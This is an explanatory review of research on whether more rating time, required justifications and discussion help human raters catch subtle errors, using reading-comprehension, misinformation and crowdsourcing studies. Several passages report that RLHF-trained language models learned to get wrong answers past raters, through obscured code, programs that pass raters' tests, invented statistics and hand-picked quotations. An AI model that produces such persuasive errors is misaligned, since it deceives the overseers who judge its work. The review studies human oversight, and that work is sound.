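# How longer rating time and structured deliberation affect the detection of subtle errors

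## What raters do, and how more time could help or fail to help

A rater is a person who judges whether a piece of work is correct, or which of two pieces is better. Raters grade AI systems' answers, label data for machine learning, and check code, accounts and medical scans before anyone relies on them. They miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, but many of the errors they miss are subtle, meaning that a competent rater often overlooks them on a first reading and recognises them once someone points them out. To catch more errors, whoever runs the work can allow more time per item or require structured deliberation, which is any set procedure for judging, such as a checklist, a written justification or a discussion with another rater. How much these measures improve accuracy depends on why the rater missed the error.

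### A rating task

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what people do when they compare two chatbot responses. They recruited 300 people online and gave each ten items. Each item had a prompt, such as a question about what to mix into beef patties, and two responses, with an average of 356 words in total. The rater read them, chose the more helpful response and picked a reason from a short list (more accurate, more concise and so on). The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, so the researchers could see which words each rater had read and for how long.

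Raters skipped more and more words as a response went on. They also skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words) than of the one they chose (about 16), and de Langis and colleagues infer that raters often decided partway through. A rater who works this way has a fair chance of missing an error in the last lines of an answer. Pairs of raters who disagreed had covered about as much of the text as pairs who agreed, so skipping did not visibly reduce agreement, though two raters who agree can both be wrong.

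A preference of this kind has no gold label, the answer that researchers treat as correct, so they can't use it to measure a rater's accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks that have one. Some raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and a language model's argument for one of the answers. Others had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a programming problem. The gold label for each passage question came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. For each program, it came from a set of tests, 34 on average.

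Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a language model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. They use the reward model because asking people to rate every output would cost too much. Developers want correct outputs, but this process optimizes for predicted approval. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalize it, and the training does nothing to discourage it.

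### The false positive rate

Suppose that a rater judges 100 outputs, and that by the gold label 60 of them are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. The detection rate is the rest of the same row, 28 out of 40, or 70%. Accuracy counts both kinds of correct verdict, 51 and 28, and comes to 79%. (In medicine a "false positive" is usually a healthy patient whom a doctor or test calls ill. Here the positive verdict is approval.)

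Accuracy and the false positive rate can change independently. A rater who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero and an accuracy of 40%. A checklist that only makes raters more suspicious will therefore lower the false positive rate, but it will also raise the number of correct outputs rejected above the current nine. Reporting only the false positive rate will make such a checklist look better than it is.

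### Honest mistakes and outputs optimized to persuade

The same error can appear as an honest mistake or in an output optimized to persuade. An honest mistake comes from a source that nobody selected, trained or paid to get it past the rater. For example, a tired programmer writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", a slip unrelated to the habits of whoever will review the code. When an output is optimized to persuade, its author or training process was rewarded when raters approved, whether or not the output was right.

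This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. During RLHF, the reward model, which imitates raters, penalizes some of the model's wrong outputs but not others, and training makes the unpenalized kind more common. The wrong outputs that remain at the end are disproportionately ones that raters miss at the level of effort they put into the original ratings. One would expect raters to do worse on such outputs under the same time limit, and Wen and colleagues found false positive rates 18 to 24 percentage points higher after RLHF. Whether extra minutes would reverse this loss depends on how detection improves with time.

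### Two models of time

Two simple models make the possibilities definite. Both are illustrations with round numbers, and nobody has fitted them to raters' data.

In the search model, a wrong output contains one flaw and the rater looks for it. In each short stretch of time the rater has the same small chance of coming across the flaw, provided it is a flaw that this rater could ever find. The share of wrong outputs that the rater has caught after t minutes is then

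c(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

Here c is the ceiling, the share of errors the rater would catch with unlimited time, and τ (tau) is the number of minutes the rater needs to catch about 63% of that share. The table gives detection rates for three combinations of c and τ.

| Time | Ceiling 90%, τ = 2 minutes | Ceiling 40%, τ = 2 minutes | Ceiling 90%, τ = 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 57% | 25% | 20% |
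| 4 minutes | 78% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 minutes | 88% | 39% | 57% |
| 32 minutes | 90% | 40% | 88% |

If the rater accepts every output in which they have found no flaw, the false positive rate is the share of flawed outputs whose flaws they have missed. With the high ceiling and the quick pace, this rate falls from 43% at two minutes to 12% at eight. With the low ceiling, it falls from 75% to 61%, and more time reduces it little further. Structured deliberation could change either the pace or the ceiling. A checklist that directs the rater to the likely places for a flaw shortens τ, and one that prompts a check the rater would never have thought of raises c.

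The formula comes from research on the speed–accuracy trade-off, the tendency of people (and of monkeys and bumblebees) to make more errors when they decide faster. Heitz (2014) reviews this research in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* and says that researchers commonly fit accuracy with an exponential approach to a limit, citing a 1977 paper by Wayne Wickelgren. Their version has a third quantity, the time before answers become better than guesses, which the search model sets to zero. Roger Ratcliff, a psychologist who favours a different account, has objected that the curve isn't derived from any theory of how people decide, though Heitz says others might consider this a strength.

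Ratcliff's account is the source of the evidence model, which suits judgments that rest on many small impressions instead of on one discovery. Each minute of reading adds an amount of evidence, positive if it favours the right verdict and negative if it favours the wrong one. The amount varies at random around an average μ (mu) with a standard deviation σ (sigma). After t minutes the total has average μt and standard deviation σ√t, since chance variations partly cancel. When the time is up, the rater gives whichever verdict the total favours, and is right with probability

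Φ(μ√t/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If μ/σ is 0.3, accuracy is 62% after one minute, 73% after four and 88% after sixteen. Time enters through its square root, so a rater whose evidence is half as strong needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy.

Unlike the search model, the formula also covers the case where what the rater reads is misleading on balance. If μ/σ is −0.1, for example, accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing and falls as the rater keeps reading, from 46% after one minute to 42% after four and 34% after sixteen.

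*A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) developed the underlying idea for experiments in which people decide whether a word was on a list they had studied. Evidence of a match drifts up and down until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for "yes" and one for "no". *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) shows how the later form of the model separates two influences on response time. Harder items make the evidence drift more slowly, while instructions to hurry bring the boundaries closer together, so people answer on less evidence. The formula above has no boundaries, and the process ends when time runs out.

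Taken literally, the evidence model implies that with any positive μ, however small, accuracy approaches 100% as time increases. Ratcliff solved the same problem in 1978 by letting the strength of the evidence vary from item to item. If μ varies between items with standard deviation η (eta), accuracy becomes Φ(μt/√(σ²t + η²t²)), which levels off at Φ(μ/η). With μ/σ and η/σ both at 0.3, accuracy is 61%, 70% and 78% after one, four and sixteen minutes, and its ceiling is 84%, the share of items on which the evidence favours the right verdict. On the other 16%, the rater becomes more likely to be wrong with every minute, which the rising average hides.

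Neither model fully applies to rating. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict theirs to single-stage choices that take up to about a second and a half, but a rater who spends ten minutes on a program goes through many stages. The model has gaps even for the choices it is meant to cover. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested 20 people at five levels of speed pressure and found patterns that the model can't explain if the pressure changes only the boundaries. The models are useful here for the shapes of their curves.

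### What persuasion could change

An output optimized to persuade might change these curves in any of three ways. It might slow detection, so that the rater is as likely to find the flaw eventually but takes longer. It might lower the ceiling by leaving only the kinds of flaws that this rater, with these tools, never finds. Or it might supply misleading evidence, making μ negative.

Wen and colleagues observed problems in outputs after RLHF that could fit each of these categories. Incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer self-contained parts, which should slow anyone who tries to follow their logic. Some incorrect programs passed every test that the raters wrote for them, and a rater who keeps writing similar tests may find nothing in another hour. Arguments about the passages contained invented statistics and hand-picked quotations, which push a trusting reader towards the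 wrong answer. The category can depend on the rater, though. An invented quotation misleads a rater who takes it at face value, but a rater who has the passage and twenty minutes to search it can find the flaw.

An experiment with a single short time limit cannot distinguish these cases. In the table above, detection at two minutes is 25% with the low ceiling and 20% with the slow pace, a difference too small for a modest experiment to detect, and at four minutes the two rates are equal. At 32 minutes, detection is 88% with the slow pace and still 40% with the low ceiling. An informative experiment would therefore have raters judge both honest mistakes and wrong outputs optimized to persuade, on tasks of similar difficulty, under several time limits, at least one of them very long. If optimization only slows detection, the detection rates for the two kinds of output will meet at the long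 limit. If it lowers the ceiling, they will level off at different values. If it supplies misleading evidence, raters will accept more of the persuasive wrong outputs the longer they have. The analysis has to keep wrong outputs separate from right ones, because a persuasive argument for a right answer helps the rater, and averaging over both would hide the harm done by persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

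Psychologists have used several deadlines in this way to separate how quickly people reach their best accuracy from how high that accuracy is. Heitz describes an experiment, published with Randall Engle in 2007, in which people with high and low working memory capacity had to name the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups started at chance and reached about the same peak accuracy, but the high-capacity group needed less time to get there. With only one intermediate deadline, the low-capacity group would simply have looked worse at the task.

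### Time limits and time spent

Raters spend longer on hard items, so comparing slow judgments with fast ones does not reliably show whether more time helps. The comparison is tempting because most rating software already records how long raters take, while experiments with several time limits are expensive.

The evidence model shows how far this can mislead. Let half the items be easy (μ/σ = 0.8) and half hard (μ/σ = 0.2).

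| | After 1 minute | After 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 79% | 95% |
| Hard items | 58% | 66% |
| All items together | 68% | 80% |

More time improves accuracy on every item, and an experimenter who assigns times at random will find that accuracy is 12 points higher at four minutes than at one. If the raters instead choose their own times, and spend one minute on the easy items and four on the hard ones, their quick judgments will be 79% accurate and their slow ones 66%. Anyone who sorted these judgments by time would conclude that taking longer lowers accuracy by 13 points, although slowness caused none of the errors and the gap comes from the difficulty of the items.

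Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the same effect with decisions that take less than a second. In their example, a person takes 400 milliseconds on easy items and errs 5% of the time, and takes 600 milliseconds on hard items and errs 20% of the time. Within each kind of item, right and wrong answers are equally fast. But in an equal mix of the two, the average error takes 560 milliseconds and the average correct answer about 490, because most of the errors come from the hard items.

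In the chatbot comparisons, De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read the responses more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Close calls may have caused both the slow reading and the disagreement. Raters who agreed were also more likely to have re-read something, but this doesn't establish cause either. Re-reading may improve judgment, or the people who re-read may be more conscientious to begin with.

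Research on speed and accuracy distinguishes between time people choose to take and time imposed on them. In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by the time they had taken. Later experimenters imposed deadlines. Heitz notes that the two methods sometimes give the same curve of accuracy against time but more often disagree, and that accuracy sorted by chosen time can rise, stay flat or fall depending on whether errors happen to be faster or slower than correct answers. Outside the laboratory, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, found that small changes in speed had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Deadlines produce much more consistent results. In *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task*, a conference abstract, 400 people judged moving dots in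 eleven groups, most with average deadlines between 200 and 2,500 milliseconds, and accuracy on the trials they attempted rose with the deadline.

When experimenters assign time limits at random, the limits are unrelated to the difficulty of the item or the diligence of the rater, so any difference in accuracy between limits, beyond chance, comes from the limits themselves. But raters may stop well before the limit. If raters with eight minutes submit their verdicts after three, accuracy levels off because they stopped early, and the highest accuracy that more time could produce remains unknown. Experimenters therefore have reason to record time spent as well, to check whether raters used the time they were given.

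## Readers given seconds or minutes to judge a text

Questions about a long story are a convenient way to test the effect of reading time, because people who read the whole story can usually answer them and people who skim it often can't. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used this difference to build *QuALITY*, a set of reading questions for testing language models. They wanted questions that required more than finding a matching phrase, so they had people answer each one both in a hurry and after reading the full text.

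### Forty-five seconds against a full reading

The texts, mostly science fiction stories, averaged about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. Five crowd workers answered each question under time limits. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked, but once they opened the text they had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared and they had 5 seconds to answer. Workers from the same pool also read whole texts with no time limit and answered 20 questions about each. All workers earned a bonus for right answers. The gold label was the majority answer among the untimed readers and the person who wrote the question.

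| Share of questions answered correctly | 45 seconds per question | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual readers, all questions | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote, all questions | 50.1% | 93.5% |
| Majority vote, hard half | 0% | 89.1% |
| Majority vote, easy half | 100% | 97.0% |

The contrast is widest in the hard half, but much of it comes from how the questions were selected. Pang and colleagues called a question hard if most of its five timed readers missed it, so by definition the timed majority is wrong on every hard question and right on every easy one. Taken at face value, the bottom row would mean that reading the whole story makes people slightly worse at easy questions. Chance also affects which questions count as hard. If each timed reader has an even chance of answering a question correctly, most of a group of five will miss it half the time. It will then count as hard,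 although about half of any new group of timed readers would get it right.

The figures for individual readers avoid this problem because they cover all the questions. Random guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. If readers guessed at random whenever they had not found the answer, they found it for 31% of the questions with the time limit and 88% without it.

Even this comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of the untimed readers. Each reader's answer counted towards the gold label, and Pang and colleagues discarded the 12% of questions on which readers reached no majority or which most of them called ambiguous or unanswerable. The 93.5% figure comes from new readers whose answers did not affect the label, but it measures the accuracy of three people voting together. These effects are far too small to explain a gap of 43 percentage points.

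Practice also made a large difference. Under the same time limit, average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers learned better ways to search, but the researchers also dropped some weak workers, which would raise the average. This 19-point rise is almost half the gap between timed and untimed readers, so accuracy under a time limit depends heavily on how used the raters are to working under it.

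Workers without a time limit answered 20 questions about each text, so their reading time was spread over many questions. Their survey responses suggest that they spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text, or at most three minutes per question, including three follow-up questions about the quality of each one. A rater who checks one AI answer about one long document spends the whole reading time on a single verdict.

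### One to two minutes, with quotations and arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested somewhat longer time limits on questions from a draft of the same dataset, and also gave judges arguments for the answers. For each question, they kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and hired professional writers to argue for each in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, so the arguments for wrong answers were optimized to persuade.

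In the main experiment, 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to read the material and another 30 to decide on an answer after it disappeared. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with quotations and arguments. The table shows their accuracy by how the researchers chose the wrong option.

| Why the wrong option looked tempting | Story | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
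|---|---|---|---|
| Most hurried readers had chosen it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Most full readers had named it the best wrong option | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy in every row, by 4 to 10 points, and cut the median judge's time from 69 seconds with the story alone to 54 seconds. A quotation shows the judge which part of the story to read, which shortens τ in the search model. This held even though half the quotations came from writers arguing for the wrong answer.

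Adding arguments to the quotations did not improve judges' accuracy. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with quotations alone, a difference that Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey ignored the arguments because they had come to mistrust them. Each argument for a wrong answer also appeared beside an argument for the right one, which limited how much it could mislead judges.

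The evidence on time limits comes from a pilot with 55 other judges, who had 60 seconds in the first round, 60 or 90 in the second, and 90 or 120 in the third. In the main text, Parrish and colleagues write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference, and that judges were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. But in the appendix, where they plot the results, they report a very small increase in accuracy from 60 to 90 seconds and add that longer limits helped most when judges had only the story.

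Both descriptions can be true if judges with only the story gained a little and the other judges gained nothing. Judges with only the story had the most searching left to do, so they would probably benefit most from extra seconds. But the pilot is poorly suited to detecting differences of a few points, because no round included both 60 and 120 seconds, and between rounds the judges gained practice and the writers learned which of their arguments had won.

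In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgment. The 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group, and they could abstain. With only a mild incentive to abstain, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added. None of these differences was statistically significant. A shortage of time probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help, because in the pilot these judges had taken a median of about two minutes over the story when they had no reason to hurry. All of them could consult the story, unlike the judges in some later experiments on debate and on consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge.

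### False headlines read in a hurry

More time might not help people judge claims they want to believe. Some psychologists hold that people use deliberation to defend their political side. If so, longer thought would push partisans further apart. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested this idea against the older view that thinking mostly corrects mistakes.

In one study, 1,012 people recruited online each saw 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half the headlines were false, and half of each kind suited Republicans and half suited Democrats. About 600 people first judged each headline within 7 seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the same headline again, with no time limit and no dots to remember, and could change their answer. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, at their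 own pace.

Without time pressure, people called fewer false headlines accurate (a lower false positive rate) and about as many true ones. The improvement was the same whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics, so the data did not support the idea that deliberation mainly serves partisanship. In an earlier test with politically neutral headlines, the 623 participants also told true from false better when they had time.

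Time did affect how much readers believed one group of true headlines, those that went against their politics. Hurried readers believed these headlines less than people who were never hurried.

Bago and colleagues combined the time limit with a memory task, so their result can't be attributed to time alone. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested a time limit without a memory task in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They had 760 people judge 32 headlines each, half of them true, either within 6 seconds or with no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it.

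Here the time limit reduced accuracy on both true and false headlines. Sultan and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true from false from their readiness to answer "true". Time pressure lowered this ability but did not change the readiness. In the earlier experiment, hurried readers believed more false headlines but, overall, no fewer true ones, which means they were both less able to tell true from false and more ready to answer "true". The memory task or the choice of headlines could explain the difference between the experiments.

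In the most recent of these experiments, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news items of up to three sentences to the phones of 110 students, three times a day for two weeks. Some items were originals or paraphrases, and others contained false information inserted by OpenAI's GPT-4. On about half of the occasions, chosen at random, the text disappeared after 7 seconds, but the students had unlimited time to answer.

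The students rated how likely each item was to be true on a five-point scale. The reading limit raised the average rating of false items by 0.22 points and did not significantly change the rating of true ones. The gap between true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Memory may explain some of this, because students without the limit could keep rereading the text while they answered.

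Across the three studies, people told true news from false better when they had more time, and in two of the three the benefit was mainly in judging false items. False headlines on social media are fairly close to outputs optimized to persuade, since their authors profit when readers take an interest, though people also click on and share things they don't believe. The GPT-4 items are a weaker match. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write fake news of the same length as the original, but nobody selected or rewarded the versions that readers believed. These experiments are therefore evidence that time can help against text written to be believed, but they did not test text that many rounds of training had fitted to the errors raters miss.

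Readers also spent very little time on each headline. In a pilot for Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people with no time limit took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline, barely longer than the 6 seconds the hurried group would have. The experiment therefore compares rushed reading with reading at an ordinary pace. People reached 72.7% accuracy when they stopped after a few seconds, which is weak evidence of how accurate they could be if they spent longer.

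### Longer false texts

Results from headlines may not carry over to argued answers about a document. A headline makes one claim and gives no reasons for it. Readers mostly judge it by whether it fits what they already know and whether the source looks respectable, which resembles the evidence model, in which many small impressions add up. An argued answer contains a chain of claims, any of which may contain the flaw. Judging it is closer to a search, because a careful rater can check the claims against the document.

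In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022), Bago, Rand and Pennycook applied their earlier method to explanations of intermediate length for famous events, such as the death of Princess Diana. Some people read the official account, in which a drunk driver lost control of the car. Others read that the royal family had ordered her murder. Another group read a text that listed supposed anomalies, such as the slow journey to hospital and a second car at the scene, without offering a theory.

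The first of two studies, with 1,028 people, used texts of several paragraphs. Hurried readers had between 31 and 62 seconds, depending on the event, which was about the average time people needed to read the texts. The time limit had no detectable effect. Hurried and unhurried readers preferred the official accounts to the conspiracy theories by about the same margin, and the same was true of the lists of anomalies.

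For the second study, Bago and colleagues chose less famous theories and shortened the texts. A thousand people read the background to each event at their own pace, then a one-paragraph explanation. The hurried readers had about 15 seconds for the explanation. This time, unhurried readers were 0.16 standard deviations better at distinguishing official accounts from conspiracy theories. The benefit appeared among people who already leaned strongly towards or against conspiracy theories, but not among those in between. Unhurried readers were also 0.06 standard deviations better at distinguishing official accounts from the lists of anomalies, but this difference was not statistically significant.

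The two studies differed in how well known the theories were as well as in the length of the texts, so they don't establish that time helps against short texts and not against long ones. Many people had made up their minds about Princess Diana long before the experiment. The second study also doesn't establish that lists of anomalies resist scrutiny better than conspiracy theories do, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. Still, a list of hand-picked facts that casts doubt on a true account is the text in these experiments most like a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and neither study found that more time protected readers from it.

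More time might not help, because the readers had no documents to check and could only compare the text with what they already knew. For example, a reader who doesn't know how long an ambulance normally takes in Paris will not find out by thinking for another minute.

Letting readers look things up doesn't always help either. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* that searching online to evaluate false news could raise belief in it by about 20 percent, with the effect concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. In the evidence model, this is the case where μ is negative and further effort makes the verdict worse. Someone rating an answer about a story is better placed, because the story itself is a reliable source.

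### Where the gains level off

The reading experiments seem to conflict. Readers gained 43 percentage points between 45 seconds and a full reading, yet judges gained almost nothing between 60 and 120 seconds. If the shares of answers found in the QuALITY experiment, 31% after 40 seconds and 88% with no limit, lie on a single curve, the search model gives 42% after one minute and 64% after two. On questions with two options, where readers guess whenever they haven't found the answer, accuracy would then rise from 71% to 82%. Parrish and colleagues used different workers and especially tempting wrong options, so the figures shouldn't match exactly, but the judges' gain was still far smaller than these 11 points.

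Part of the explanation may be that judges stopped early. In the main experiment, the median judge who had only the story answered after 69 of the 90 seconds. Judges earned a fixed sum per question plus a bonus for a right answer, so searching longer lowered their hourly pay unless it made them more accurate.

The other likely explanation is that judges given one or two minutes can only search a long text, not read it. A story of 4,500 words takes about 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Searching works well for some questions. As a check on attention, Pang and colleagues mixed in questions that workers could answer within the 45-second limit, for example by searching for a quoted phrase, and workers got 83.8% of these right. For a question about why a character acted as he did, there may be no phrase to search for, in which case a second minute of searching helps no more than the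 first.

If this is right, accuracy rises in steps, levelling off when raters have got all they can from one way of working and rising again once they have time for another. Similar accuracy at two time limits therefore doesn't mean that raters couldn't do better with more time. An experimenter who tried only 60, 90 and 120 seconds could reasonably have concluded that people can't exceed about 70% on these questions, although individual readers of the full text were right more than 90% of the time.

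There is very little evidence on time limits between two minutes and a full reading. In the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, judges worked under a five-minute limit. When they had the story and quotations, they were right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer. But they were a selected group who could skip questions they found doubtful, and no comparable judges worked under a shorter or longer limit. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for questions about long passages. That is enough time to search a story for a claim but not to read it through, so the errors that raters miss in three minutes may be a poor guide to those they would miss in thirty.

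## Crowd workers asked to justify or discuss their labels

Crowd workers often spend less than a minute on a label. Sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay them a few cents per item, so slow work lowers their hourly pay, and the employer sees only the final label. Some researchers have therefore tried to improve how workers use their time by making them give a reason for each label or discuss it with a worker who disagrees.

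### Copying out the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested a low-effort form of justification. Workers saw a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted and a web page, and rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task they gave only the rating, and in the other they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version. According to the gold labels, which came from a long-running series of search-engine evaluations called TREC, 54% of the pages were relevant. One of the researchers labelled 200 pages without seeing the gold labels and matched 95% of them.

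A worker who gave only a rating was right 65% of the time, and a worker who also copied a passage was right 80% of the time. The researchers ignored the passages when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from requiring workers to copy one. Among workers who had completed at least 20 items, the requirement added only two seconds to the average time, from 27 to 29 seconds. These workers had been much slower on their first few items, and their times fell more gradually when they had to copy a passage.

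McDonnell and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gain. People who must support a rating have to think about it more carefully. Finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes at least as much work as doing the task honestly, so cheating saves no effort. Workers also know that an employer can easily check a passage.

More reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because experienced workers gained at least as much accuracy as newer ones while spending only two extra seconds. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) divided part of the data by experience. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among newer workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones.

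Careless workers may also have avoided the harder task. Both versions paid five cents, and people on Mechanical Turk can abandon a task that seems like too much work for the money. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have affected the comparison. Someone who buys labels from a crowd benefits whether the requirement makes workers more accurate or drives careless ones away, but a company with a fixed staff of raters would benefit only if it made the same people more accurate.

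In a third version, reviewers saw the page with the first worker's rating and passage, and either confirmed the rating or changed it. Where five people judged a page, an algorithm combined their ratings and gave more weight to workers who seemed reliable. The table compares the versions, and its last column shows the sum of experienced workers' average times.

| Task | People per page | Accuracy | Total working time |
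|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 1 | 65% | 27 seconds |
| Rating and passage | 1 | 80% | 29 seconds |
| Rating and passage, then one reviewer | 2 | 85% | 55 seconds |
| Rating only | 5 | 86% | 135 seconds |
| Rating and passage | 5 | 92% | 145 seconds |
| Rating and passage, then four reviewers | 5 | 96% | 133 seconds |

One worker and one reviewer did about as well as five people who gave only ratings, in less than half the time. Three workers who copied passages reached nearly 90%.

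However, the 15-point gain for single workers may be too high. If five people judge independently and each is right 65% of the time, a majority will be right 76% of the time. Kutlu and colleagues report 84% for a simple majority vote, which would fit individual accuracy of about 70%. Workers voted on all four grades of relevance, which may explain some of the mismatch. The gain for groups of five, from 86% to 92%, is smaller but doesn't depend on the doubtful 65% figure.

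McDonnell and colleagues also report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. These figures probably describe the joint verdict of four reviewers, because they imply a final accuracy of 96%, which matches the result for four reviewers and not the 85% for one.

Researchers have also used the passages to filter ratings, with mixed results. When McDonnell and colleagues kept only the ratings of workers who had copied similar passages, the accuracy of groups of five rose from 92% to 96%. The same filter reduced accuracy in Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), *Crowd vs. Expert*, for which the team collected about 25,000 more judgments.

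Quoted passages are also better evidence for some judgments than for others. A worker can quote two sentences to show that a page is relevant, but can't show that a page is irrelevant this way, because the rest of it might be relevant. Some workers who rejected a page simply typed "N/A". Raters who look for errors have a similar problem when they accept an answer, because they have no mistake to quote. If an employer asked for evidence only with rejections, accepting would become the easier choice.

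### When rejecting an output takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of requiring extra work for only one verdict. They had 2,784 people check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted the errors. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.

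Having to supply the correct value mainly made participants more willing to accept figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones (a higher false positive rate) but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, and a regression that adjusted for age, sex, time spent and other factors found no difference. An employer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement even though more errors got through.

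McDonnell and colleagues avoided this imbalance by asking for a passage with every rating. They had considered asking for one only when a worker called a page relevant, but expected workers to favour the easier answer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a figure is wrong and another find the right value.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the offer did not change accuracy.

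### A time limit on relevance judgments

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge the relevance of documents under several kinds of time limit and with no limit, then compared their judgments with expert labels. Time limits improved the overall quality of the judgments, which was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

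The experienced workers in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment chose to take almost exactly that long. A limit of about half a minute therefore probably leaves enough time for the task and mainly prevents distraction. This also fits the finding that a required passage helped without adding much time, since in both cases workers did better by making good use of half a minute.

But judging relevance differs from finding a subtle error. A reader can often tell within a few lines that a page is about adopting dogs. To catch a wrong adoption fee in the last paragraph, the reader has to get that far and compare the fee with another source. Accuracy in judging a page's topic may level off at 30 seconds, while accuracy in checking its details may keep rising for many minutes.

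### Arguing with another worker

A worker who has misunderstood the instructions can copy out a passage and still be wrong, but another worker may notice the misunderstanding. Ryan Drapeau and colleagues used this idea in MicroTalk (2016), where workers answered a question, justified their answer, read someone else's justification for the opposite answer, and could then change their minds. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) instead paired workers who disagreed and let them argue live by text message for as long as they found it useful.

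Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 hard questions about whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place. The official rules are easy to get wrong. For example, calling someone a national official counts as evidence that she lives in that country, but calling her a city official doesn't count as evidence that she lives in that city. All the workers had trained on the rules, answered a set of simple test questions without a mistake, and practised telling good justifications from bad ones.

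| | One written counter-argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38 |
| Average gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average time for each argument | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Pay for each argument | 5 cents | 50 cents |

Workers in the discussion group had about one discussion per question, while those in the other group read a counter-argument on about three-quarters of the questions. The written arguments took about 10 seconds per question and raised accuracy by 7 points, while discussion took nearly four minutes and raised it by 17. The written arguments therefore raised accuracy far more per second. Some of the discussion time was spent waiting for replies, and Chen and colleagues expect that a system without live chat would cost much less.

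These gains are net figures, so they don't show how often argument turned right answers into wrong ones. A gain of 17 points could mean that workers corrected 17% of their answers and spoiled none, or that they corrected 30% and spoiled 13%. A second experiment, with a word game, allows a closer estimate. Twelve workers had to pick, from seven to ten candidates, the one word related to some clues but not to others. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. If every worker answered all seven questions, 56 of the 84 answers were right before discussion and 83 afterwards, so argument spoiled at most one right answer.

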